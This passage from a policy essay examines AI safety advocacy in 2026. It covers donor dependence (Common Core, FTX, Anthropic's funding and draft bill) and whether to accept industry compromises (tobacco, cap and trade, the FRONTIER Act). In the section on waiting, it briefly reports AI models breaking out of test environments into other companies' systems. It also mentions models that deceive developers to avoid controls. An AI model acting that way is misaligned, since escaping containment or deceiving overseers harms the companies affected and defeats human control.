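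AI companies could also come to depend on one party. If they relied on Republicans to stop federal rules, then like the NRA, they would be safe for as long as the party could block bills. They would be less safe than the NRA in states with Democratic legislatures, because no constitutional right comparable to the right to own guns protects them from state regulation.

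## What it costs a cause to depend on a few donors

When a cause relies on a few donors, its opponents can attack the donors instead of the policy, and one donor's disgrace can hurt every group he funded. Rich donors don't always bring such trouble. A few foundations and the donor Tim Gill paid for much of the campaign for same-sex marriage, and its gains have lasted. But the Common Core, a set of American school standards that also had a very rich backer, set off a public revolt within about three years.

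### How the Common Core spread

The Common Core lists what children should be able to do in mathematics and English in each school year. American states run their own schools, and federal law bars the national government from dictating standards. Before 2010 the states' expectations differed widely. *How Business Got Schooled in the War Over Common Core* (Elkind, 2015) gives the example of Mississippi, which in 2007 rated 90% of its fourth-graders as proficient readers when only 19% reached that level in a national exam.

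In 2008 Gene Wilhoit, who led the association of state education chiefs at the time, and David Coleman, a fellow advocate of national standards, asked Bill Gates to pay for the standards. *The Washington Post's ‘Tense’ Talk With Bill Gates on Common Core* (Walsh, 2014) reports that Wilhoit waited weeks to hear that Gates had agreed.

The Gates Foundation then funded almost every stage of the work, from drafting to promotion. Elkind puts its spending at more than $220 million. The Washington Post puts it at more than $200 million, in an investigation that Portside reposted as *How Bill Gates Pulled Off the Swift Common Core Revolution*. Education Week (2015) gives only $90 million for "educational standards", presumably because it counted fewer kinds of grant. The foundation also paid $959,116 for the most detailed outside appraisal, in which the Fordham Institute, a right-leaning think tank,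 judged the new standards "clearly superior" to those of most states.

By the end of 2011, 45 states had adopted the standards, and Republicans governed more than half of them. The Obama administration had helped with a $4.35 billion grant competition, in which states could earn 70 of 500 points for approving better standards and tests by August 2010. Many states badly needed the money because of the recession. Adoption usually took only a public meeting and a vote of the state education board. Tony Bennett, Indiana's elected schools superintendent, remembered no controversy or criticism.

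This insider strategy worked about as well as one can. But few parents had heard of the standards, and Elkind considers that a huge mistake, because opponents organised before most potential supporters knew there was anything to defend. Gates later said the early days "almost went too easy for us".

### The revolt

Conservative parents began the opposition to the Common Core. Gayle Ruzicka, a Utah volunteer for the conservative group Eagle Forum, called the standards "Obamacore". In Indiana, Heather Crossin became alarmed when her eight-year-old had to explain for homework why three times nine is 27 and she couldn't help. She founded a protest group, and a national conservative organisation set up its website and helped write its leaflets. In November 2012 Bennett lost his seat to a Democrat who was sceptical of the standards and had spent far less. The Republican National Committee condemned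 the standards the following April.

Teachers' unions had endorsed the standards but objected when states rushed to judge teachers by the new tests. Gates's money drew attacks from both sides. The education historian Diane Ravitch, a critic of his school reforms, called the episode "the closest thing to an educational coup" in American history. In *The Inside Story of How Bill Gates Bought the Common Core Standards* (2014), she complained that his foundation had paid almost every major education group to study or promote the standards. From the right, *One Man's Money*, published on the website of the activist Phyllis Schlafly, accused him of experimenting on a generation of children.

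The revolt led Indiana to withdraw from the Common Core in early 2014, and South Carolina and Oklahoma soon followed. Oklahoma's governor, Mary Fallin, defended the standards in a speech that January and signed their repeal in June. General Electric, which had announced an $18 million grant for the Common Core in 2012, stopped funding it after Tea Party protesters picketed its shareholders' meeting, although the company denies that it retreated.

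It is hard to say how much of this resulted from Gates's money. Education Week (2014) reported a national poll in which 60% opposed the standards, generally because they thought teachers would lose flexibility. Cheryl Oldham of the US Chamber of Commerce, which supported the standards, believed there would have been no backlash under a Republican president. Opponents also made up claims, such as a plan to scan children's irises, and could have done so whoever funded the standards.

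The opponents also had billionaire backers in Charles and David Koch, who sponsored several of the groups behind the revolt. Gates failed to change Charles Koch's mind over dinner in February 2014. The Kochs' support did little obvious harm to the repeal campaign, perhaps because parents like Crossin had started it and continued to speak for it.

### A popular idea with an unpopular name

The journal Education Next tested how much the name "Common Core" affected people's support for the standards. Its pollsters asked one random group whether they supported using "the Common Core" in their state, and another whether they supported standards for reading and maths "that are the same across the states". Both versions explained that states would use the standards to hold schools accountable. Researchers repeated the experiment in Louisiana, where the governor was fighting his own schools chief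 over the standards.

| Survey | Respondents | Support with the name | Support without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2014 | Everyone | 53% | 68% |
| Louisiana, 2015 | Everyone | 39% | 67% |
| Louisiana, 2015 | Republicans | 22% | 71% |
| Louisiana, 2015 | Democrats | 57% | 72% |
| National, 2017 | Everyone | 41% | 61% |
| National, 2017 | Republicans | 32% | 64% |
| National, 2017 | Democrats | 49% | 61% |

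The journal's editor, quoted by WFSU (2014), said the name had made little difference in 2012. Dislike of the name evidently grew as the political fight became better known. Between 2013 and 2014, support for the standards when identified by name fell from 57% to 43% among Republicans and barely changed among Democrats.

The gap may overstate how irrational the opposition was, because the question without the name described only the idea of common standards. Someone can like that idea and still dislike the standards their state has adopted. The experiment also can't show whether people were reacting to Gates, Obama, the tests or the confusing homework, since the name could remind them of any of these.

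Education Next's *Partisanship and Public Opinion on the Common Core* compares the result with No Child Left Behind, the federal school law that President George W. Bush signed. Naming that law also reduced support for it near the end of his presidency, mainly among Democrats. Association with a president was apparently enough to make a policy less popular, even though people liked its contents and no billionaire donor was involved. So although the Common Core experiments are good evidence that a popular policy can lose support because of its name, they are weak evidence that a donor is the reason.

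### What the states kept

Most states kept most of the Common Core standards. The research firm Abt Associates counted 46 states that had adopted them, including one that adopted only the English part. By January 2017, eight had repealed or withdrawn them, 21 had changed them and 17 had left them alone. *Clarifying Common Core* (Sparks, 2017) reports that most of the revisions were not substantial. Elkind found that 27 states had renamed their standards, usually with small amendments. CBS News reported that Illinois changed the name and kept the wording.

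Achieve, a nonprofit that promotes high academic standards, reviewed 24 states that had revised their standards and found that they had largely kept the most important features of the Common Core (Sawchuk 2017, *Even When States Revise Standards, the Core of the Common Core Remains*). Achieve had an interest in this finding because it had worked for national standards for two decades. But opponents of the Common Core agreed, at least about Indiana. *One Man's Money* complained that drafts of the state's replacement matched the Common Core by about 90%.

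Some politicians wanted credit for repealing the Common Core without doing the work of repealing it. When Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, announced the end of the standards in January 2020, Education Week (2020) noted that such announcements had been popular for years and had often changed very little. Florida and Oklahoma did eventually drop the maths standards. Dozens of other states still used them in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Some 15 years after disastrous debut, Common Core Math endures* (2025).

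By then, schools had bought textbooks, retrained teachers and planned lessons around the standards, much as airlines had built their networks around deregulation. A former maths director for Washington State, who had urged officials to keep the standards, told Piedmont Exedra that dropping them would have abruptly disrupted districts that had spent ten years adapting. In Arizona, business leaders lobbied senators one by one in 2015, and the state senate voted 16 to 13 against repeal.

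The shared tests did much worse. Forty-three states had joined one of two groups developing them, but by the end of 2015 only about half were still members. The tests were meant to show whether pupils met the standards and to allow comparisons between states. States found that they could calm angry parents by dropping the tests and keeping the standards. A requirement that AI companies submit their models to outside testing looks more like the abandoned tests than the standards.

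The policy's survival doesn't prove that it worked, either. Average national maths scores fell by three points in fourth grade and nine in eighth grade between 2009 and the mid-2020s. Supporters reply that teaching and materials matter more than standards. The pandemic also closed schools during that period.

### Carrick Flynn and the collapse of FTX

In 2022, the network of people worried about AI risk learned about relying on one donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism and the main funder of a super PAC called Protect Our Future. The PAC spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Flynn, who had never held elected office, had worked on AI governance at Oxford University but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics.

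The money soon became an issue in the race. When the House Democrats' main super PAC added about $1 million for Flynn, his rivals jointly protested. The campaign arm of the Hispanic members of Congress spent heavily on Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. In May, Salinas won with about 37% of the vote and Flynn came second with 18%. Protect Our Future had spent more than $700 for each of his roughly 13,000 votes.

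The advertising probably helped Flynn more than it hurt him, since few first-time candidates with no local following finish second in a field of nine. Salinas had a record in the legislature and might have won anyway. On the same day, Valerie Foushee won in North Carolina, where Protect Our Future had spent about $1 million supporting her. The Oregon result suggests that what one donor can buy is limited, and that spending so much on an unknown candidate can unite his rivals. It can't show how many voters rejected Flynn because of the donor.

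FTX collapsed that November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money to make more than $100 million in political donations. His foundation, the FTX Future Fund, had promised grants to many groups working on AI risk. Its staff resigned within days of the collapse and warned that much of the promised money would never arrive. Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of effective altruism, later agreed to return almost $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

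The groups clearly lost money when FTX collapsed, and effective altruism became associated with its fraud. It is harder to find a law or a meeting that they lost because of the scandal. Within a year of the collapse, advocates had their greatest success with Sunak's government, and Biden signed his executive order on AI. Advocates might have had better access without the scandal, but officials who wanted help with AI still accepted it.

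### Fellows in congressional offices

In October 2023 Politico reported that a philanthropic network was paying people to work on AI policy inside the American government. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows might steer Congress's attention towards speculative dangers and push it towards licensing rules that would benefit the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had past financial and personal ties to some of those companies.

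Open Philanthropy replied that it had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon said its programme didn't exist to promote a particular policy. Both replies may be true, but a funder can still influence a programme by deciding which subject needs experts. Donor-funded fellowships were also well established in Congress. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were supporting another group of AI fellows there through a scientific association.

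The criticism spread to academic debate. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), researchers concerned with bias and other present harms complained that the AI safety side was better organised and good at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, while some people in AI safety dispute that their side has more resources. Bristow and colleagues call these two camps stereotypes and don't endorse either side's charges.

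Horizon survived the coverage, and three years later Segerie was still recommending it as a way into government. The only sign of lost access is Leicht's report that Trump officials discount advice they can trace to major donors. If he is right, the loss came late and was limited to one party, and it would not have shown up in 2023, when Democrats controlled the White House and the Senate.

### Whether a bid for power provokes resistance

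In 2024, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, offered a general explanation for such criticism. He argued that the AI safety community tends to increase its own power by raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring like-minded people for jobs and grants, and trying to stop the release of some research. He didn't accuse its members of selfishness. Any campaign needs some power, but he thought this one sought more than most because it was unusually focused on results, felt great urgency and concentrated on elites.

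Outsiders can't see a group's motives, and a group that wants influence to prevent a catastrophe will often do the same things as one that wants it for its own sake. People therefore judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo considered this sensible, because people often invent good reasons for policies that benefit them. He listed attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism and the growth of a movement for faster, open AI development as evidence of resistance to groups that seek power. He expected this resistance to become more skilful as control over AI became more valuable. He recommended informing the public and preventing anyone from concentrating power, and he warned people against believing that it is their job to make sure everything turns out well.

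A counterargument is that every cause needs funders and opponents will attack any source of money. The Anti-Saloon League collected money from tens of thousands of churches, and its enemies still called it a minority imposing its will. PauseAI has spent very little, but opponents can use a stranger's messages in its chat forum against it. A group that refused large gifts might lose its staff without becoming better liked. One reader of Ngo's essay suggested that advocates should also get better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this would be uncooperative.

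Ngo partly anticipated this reply. He wrote that people easily overrate bad publicity and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would. Moreover, most of the items on his list are criticism rather than lost votes. But the reply deals only with declared opponents. The parents in Indiana had no position on school standards until they discovered that somebody had changed the standards without asking them. A cause can lose neutral people like them by accumulating influence out of sight, and the surprise may matter more to them than the size of the donations.

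### Anthropic as a donor and a lobbyist

A company that funds advocacy has a direct interest in the resulting law. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, the advocates' main election group, and critics have variously accused the company of seeking rules that are too strict or too weak.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exemptions for small developers. California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main duties. This is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but Anthropic might still like to see larger rivals regulated.

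The AI safety movement's election money also drew attacks from the left. In 2026 a committee in the Public First network spent more than $1.6 million in the last week of a North Carolina primary to help Congresswoman Foushee, whom Bankman-Fried's super PAC had also supported in 2022. *AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi 2026) notes that the advertisements never mentioned AI, and it treats Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as one lobby. Andrabi works for Justice Democrats, which had backed Foushee's losing opponent.

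Andrabi describes a measurable drawback. He writes that record numbers of candidates now refuse money from AIPAC, and that the group has resorted to super PACs with misleading names. If candidates began to refuse money from AI companies in the same way, Public First would lose influence however much it raised.

The most serious dispute began on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies and would displace state laws on the most advanced models. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

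Under the draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thought that Anthropic's business interests had won, though he praised the draft's provisions on security and on AI systems that escape containment. Alex Bores also criticized the draft, even though a network with Anthropic's money had supported him heavily in June.

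Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered critics of the company's draft bill within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company wanted. He said that the risk threshold came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a law that did not also constrain state or federal regulation. He promised to revise the section on state laws.

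Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was not satisfied. He accepts that the government could abuse a power to block models, but he thinks officials must be able to act first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. He also objected to Anthropic offering Congress this text as a starting point. That is a problem for the rest of the movement, because legislators who know Anthropic as the safety-minded company may take its draft as the most that safety advocates want, and other groups then have to explain that it isn't.

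On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build AI that improves itself, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

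The signatories include many leaders of the groups that want AI risk policy, among them Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Segerie, who works quietly with French officials, signed, and so did Holly Elmore, who organises protests, so disagreement over Anthropic doesn't simply divide insiders from outsiders. The names shown on the website don't include Carson or Stewart, whose group had accepted Anthropic's money. The election wing of the movement depends on a donor that much of the rest has publicly rejected.

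The statement is weaker evidence that the public has turned against Anthropic. It also attracted people who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon, and they would oppose most of the laws that Elmore or Segerie want. It did not visibly deter investors either. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

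The clearest result of this criticism so far is Cimino's promise to rewrite part of a draft bill. Calvin and others got it by publicly objecting to a company whose money supports their side's election campaigns. Similar objections could become harder to make. The share sale will make many Anthropic employees rich, and Leicht expects some of them to become major donors to AI safety. Groups that accept their money would formally have hundreds of donors, but a fall in one company's share price could reduce all their gifts at once.

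## When to accept a compromise with industry

Anthropic's draft bill would have removed state laws in exchange for some federal oversight. Many AI safety advocates had already refused a similar trade in June 2026, and they still disagree about whether refusing was wise.

Suppose a deal would produce rules worth 10 points a year for ten years, or 100 points in total. If advocates refuse, they might get better rules worth 16 points a year, but only after a three-year wait, for a total of 112 points over the decade. If the deal is certain to pass, refusing makes sense only if the better rules are more than about 89% likely. If they are 50% likely, refusing loses an average of 44 points. But if the deal has only a one-in-five chance of passing, refusing at the same 50% odds loses an average of about 9 points, because the deal would probably have failed anyway. Anything the deal would take away,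 such as state laws or the right to sue, is a further reason to refuse.

### The tobacco deal of 1997

By the spring of 1997, more than 20 American states were suing tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers. On 3 April the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds secretly met state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Virginia. One public health advocate, Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined them. In June the negotiators announced a deal. According to Publishers Weekly, Mississippi's attorney general called it "the most historic public health agreement in history".

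The tobacco companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up billboards and cartoon characters, and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They would also pay penalties if teenage smoking didn't fall far enough. In return, they would face no more class actions and no punitive damages for past misconduct, and they would never have to pay successful plaintiffs more than $5 billion in a year. Only Congress could take away other people's right to sue, so the deal needed a law.

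Many anti-smoking campaigners were furious, partly because few of them had known about the talks. The American Lung Association and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights opposed any legal protection for the companies. Lawsuits had forced the companies to negotiate and were exposing internal documents about what the companies had known. The former FDA commissioner David Kessler and the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop wanted fewer restrictions on the FDA's powers.

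In April 1998 a Senate committee under John McCain voted 19 to 1 for a tougher bill. It raised the companies' payments to about $516 billion and kept a yearly cap on damages but dropped most of their other legal protection. The companies abandoned the deal a week later and spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill. In May the Senate voted to remove the cap. The bill failed on 17 June, when its supporters won 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

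Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told this story in *Smoke in Their Eyes*. He blamed the industry and its allies in Congress for weakening the bill, but concluded that the "killing blows" came from the anti-smoking movement's own leaders. That is hard to accept for the final vote, because the companies had walked out before the Senate removed the cap, and nearly all the senators who voted to block the bill were Republicans, many of whom objected to its taxes and spending. Restoring the cap might not have won the three more votes the bill needed.

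Pertschuk's criticism is more convincing for the second half of 1997, when the companies still supported the deal and a united movement could have asked Congress to pass it with a few improvements. Whether Congress would have agreed is unknown.

In November 1998, 46 states settled with the tobacco companies without going through Congress. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and to fund a national anti-smoking foundation. But the settlement gave the FDA no authority and set no penalties for teenage smoking. Washington Monthly (2001) called the reforms "relatively toothless" and complained that states had mostly spent the money on things like potholes and budget gaps.

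That judgement was a little harsh. The companies immediately raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, and the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, although the settlement was only one of several causes. The companies also got much less than they had wanted. The states dropped their own claims, but smokers could still sue, individually or in class actions. Minnesota's attorney general, who had opposed the 1997 deal, took his state's case to trial and settled separately for about $6 billion and the release of millions of pages of company documents.

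Other critics objected to making policy through lawsuits at all. According to the Independent Institute, the political scientist Martha Derthick thought the 1998 settlement had pushed democratic politics aside. Viscusi also attacked it in *Smoke-Filled Rooms*, though he has often testified for the industry. Their complaint about legitimacy applies at least as well to the 1997 talks, where one advocate spoke for a movement that hadn't chosen him, although Congress would have voted on that deal.

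Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, in a law that both Myers's organisation and Philip Morris supported. The law gave the companies no protection from lawsuits. The advocates who had refused the 1997 deal therefore got federal regulation without conceding immunity, but it took 12 years. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year in that period, and nobody knows how many of them the deal would have saved. Waiting worked as well as it did because the courts kept pressure on the companies while Congress did nothing.

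### The climate bargain of 2009

In climate policy, the largest environmental groups accepted a bargain with industry. Fossil fuel companies helped defeat all three cap-and-trade bills that reached a Senate vote between 2003 and 2008, according to Bartosiewicz and Miley. Because of this opposition, several environmental groups joined companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy in 2007 in the US Climate Action Partnership, which had 32 members by the end of 2008.

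Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and issues a matching number of permits, which companies can buy and sell. The environmental groups wanted a national limit that would tighten over time, and the companies wanted predictable rules and many free permits. The House bill, by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, gave away most permits at first. It also suspended state cap-and-trade programmes from 2012 to 2017 and restricted the government's use of the Clean Air Act against greenhouse gases. It passed 219 to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against.

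The Senate never voted on it. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) explains that the partnership had counted on its business members to bring in Republican votes, because Democrats from fossil fuel states usually opposed limits on carbon. The partnership did not get those votes. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left it in February 2010. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican working on a Senate version, withdrew in April, and Democratic leaders gave up in July.

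In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) compared this failure with the health care law that Congress passed in March 2010. Both campaigns bargained with industry, but the health care campaign also had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and local groups that organised in the states and pushed Democrats from the left. In her account, climate campaigners invested in bargaining among insiders instead. When the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, frightened Republicans away from any deal, the climate bill had no organised supporters outside Washington to defend it.

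Some critics thought Skocpol was too hard on the environmental groups. One reply in Grist argued that many others had failed to foresee the Tea Party, but agreed with her that the main obstacle was the radicalisation of the conservative movement. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the partnership, suggested that campaigns sometimes lose because of poor execution rather than a bad plan. Skocpol answered in Grist that calling the bill a near miss encouraged its supporters to change too little. She thought success would require a Democratic majority in the Senate, a weaker 60-vote rule and more pressure from voters on reluctant Democrats.

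Others objected to the bill itself. The Carbon Tax Center (2013) criticized Skocpol's report and a similar one by Bartosiewicz and Miley for overlooking the mistake of hiding the carbon price from the public. Both reports did praise a rival bill by Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, which would have made polluters bid for permits and returned most of the money to households. Another article in Grist warned that a bill weak enough to pass might have done too little about global warming. It argued that half of a health care reform still helps many people, but that small steps on climate had come too late.

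Skocpol's explanation fits what happened, but health care was an easier issue for Democrats. Their senators were mostly united on it, while on climate, those from coal and oil states had constituents who could lose their jobs. Local organising might have moved some of these senators, but a comparison of two bills can't show how many. There is stronger evidence against the partnership's plan, which made concessions to companies to win votes that those companies could not deliver.

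The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed the Senate under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. It paid companies to produce clean energy instead of charging them for emissions, and it left state cap-and-trade programmes alone. Three years later, Republicans used the same procedure to cut much of it back. The state programmes that the 2009 cap-and-trade bill would have suspended have done better. Carson (2010), in *Washington Descends Deeper into Climate Gridlock, California and the States Creep Forward*, judged federal cap and trade dead for the time being, but California started its own programme in 2013, and in 2025 its legislature extended it to 2045.

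### The Great American AI Act

Like the climate bill, the AI bargain of June 2026 offered federal rules in exchange for limits on what states could do. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call (2026) named two more supporters from each party. The sponsors called it a discussion draft because they wanted comments before introducing a bill.

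The draft would require large AI developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and submit to outside audits. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license auditors. In exchange, it would impose a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which Obernolte had supported, offered almost nothing in return.

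In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the federal rules would be considerably stronger than the state laws they copied. Illinois will require audits, but the companies will choose and pay their auditors, who will then have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of bad auditors. It could also set minimum standards for safety plans, whereas xAI meets California's requirement with a plan that describes its practices only in general terms.

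The draft also had gaps. Bullock couldn't find a clear penalty for a company that hired an auditor and then ignored its advice. Employees who reported a serious danger would be protected only if the company had broken federal law, although some dangerous AI work may be legal. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the federal definition of a safety incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid controls, though unlike the state laws, it didn't require actual harm.

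Bullock objected mainly to the preemption. If the draft had replaced only the California, New York and Illinois laws on severe AI risks, he thought most of the AI safety community would have supported it or stayed neutral. But he expected courts to judge a state law by its effects rather than its stated subject. A rule on selling chatbots could therefore count as a rule on developing them, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. The draft would almost certainly have blocked a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly other states' child safety laws.

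Bullock was even more worried about laws that states hadn't written yet. A three-year freeze would have covered the period when more dangerous models might make stronger rules politically possible. He called the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed.

The draft had little support from the leaders of either party. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

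Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Washington group that Brad Carson helped to found, rejected the draft and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules and repeatedly linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft and was criticizing the campaign, but the message he describes would make sense for a group allied with child safety campaigners and unions. Those allies had come together to defeat the 2025 moratorium, and most of them would never accept preemption in return for rules on catastrophic AI risks.

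Leicht doubts that the draft would have passed even without the advertisements. He is more concerned that the next politician who cares about severe AI risks but disagrees with the safety groups on something else may see what happened to Trahan and avoid the subject. This is a reasonable fear, but Trahan herself didn't react that way. She and Obernolte introduced a revised bill on 23 July, with the same four supporters.

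### Whether waiting improved the terms

The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, kept the draft's rules for the most advanced AI models and dropped most of the rest. According to the official summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from these models. That was much closer to the narrow trade Bullock had suggested. The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders against a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* found that developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft.

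By early December three stronger proposals were available:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What the federal government could do | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | License auditors and set minimum standards for safety plans | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and issue emergency orders | Blocks new duties concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI |
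| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Trahan (D) | Have outside evaluators assess models, and block dangerous ones | Allows stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Put its own evaluators inside companies, set binding standards and block releases | Allows stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act, December | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Decide whether a developer may release an advanced model | Allows stronger state laws |

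*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The act would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities, and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, a long time given how quickly AI is improving.

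The changes in what Republicans and others have offered since 2025 are the best evidence that refusing to compromise has worked. In 2025 Republicans proposed a freeze on state laws and offered advocates almost nothing in exchange. By June 2026 the offer included audits, by July the freeze was much narrower, and none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Even a Republican, Maloy, has now put her name to a proposal without preemption. She says in her colleague's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

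Advocates who refused the June draft can't claim all the credit, because developments in AI also gave politicians new reasons to act. Trahan had joined Obernolte after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In the following months, AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems. Jacobs mentioned those incidents when she announced the SAFE AI Act. Democrats also won control of Congress in November, which gave them less reason to accept Obernolte's terms.

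It is also unclear whether hostile advertisements or friendly comments changed the July bill. Representative Scott Peters, an original supporter, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that he had backed the first draft "so we could develop a better bill". He also thanked researchers and advocates for their help. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the bill after its sponsors spent seven weeks revising it. Peters had an interest in presenting the process as a success, but his account suggests that advocates could have improved the terms without rejecting the draft outright.

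The December proposals are also better partly because their sponsors gave up less to win Republican votes. Obernolte hasn't formally joined Trahan's November revision, although she says they are still talking. The MONITOR Act has no Republican sponsor, and the SAFE AI Act has one. Each bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who has repeatedly asked Congress to override state AI laws. Even much milder AI bills have struggled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

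State laws make it less risky to wait for a stronger federal law, much as lawsuits did for tobacco. California already requires some disclosure, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add audits in 2028. But these states can't match the expertise of a federal regulator, and the White House is fighting state laws in court. Evidence against the tobacco companies accumulated while their product stayed much the same, whereas AI models may become far more dangerous in three years. A strong law that arrives late could therefore do less good than a moderate one now.

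Without a federal law, the executive branch has also made up its own rules. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. By December the White House had told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year. Advocates have therefore got part of what the June draft offered without giving up any state laws. But a president can drop the audit requirement as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order on safety tests, and Bullock warns that such improvised controls give companies no proper legal process.

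What Congress and the states do in 2027 and 2028 should settle much of the dispute. If Congress passes audits at least as strong as those in the June draft and leaves most state laws in place, the groups that refused will have been right to wait. They will also have a good case if Congress stays deadlocked but several states pass strong laws that the draft would have blocked. If neither happens, or if Congress eventually accepts broad preemption in return for weaker rules, the June draft will look like a missed opportunity. Even then, critics of the refusal would have to show that enough Republicans would have voted for the draft. The record so far doesn't show that, and Obernolte and the other Republicans involved in the negotiations are best placed to say.

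## What election spending achieved in 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the Congress that will decide what happens to these AI bills. Democrats won both chambers and took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They also gained more than 40 House seats, according to *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups active in AI politics.

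Single-issue groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and AI spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and in close races they mostly backed losers. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. But most of the losers were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, so these losses alone don't show that such money now provokes resistance instead of earning deference.

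### AIPAC's turn to elections

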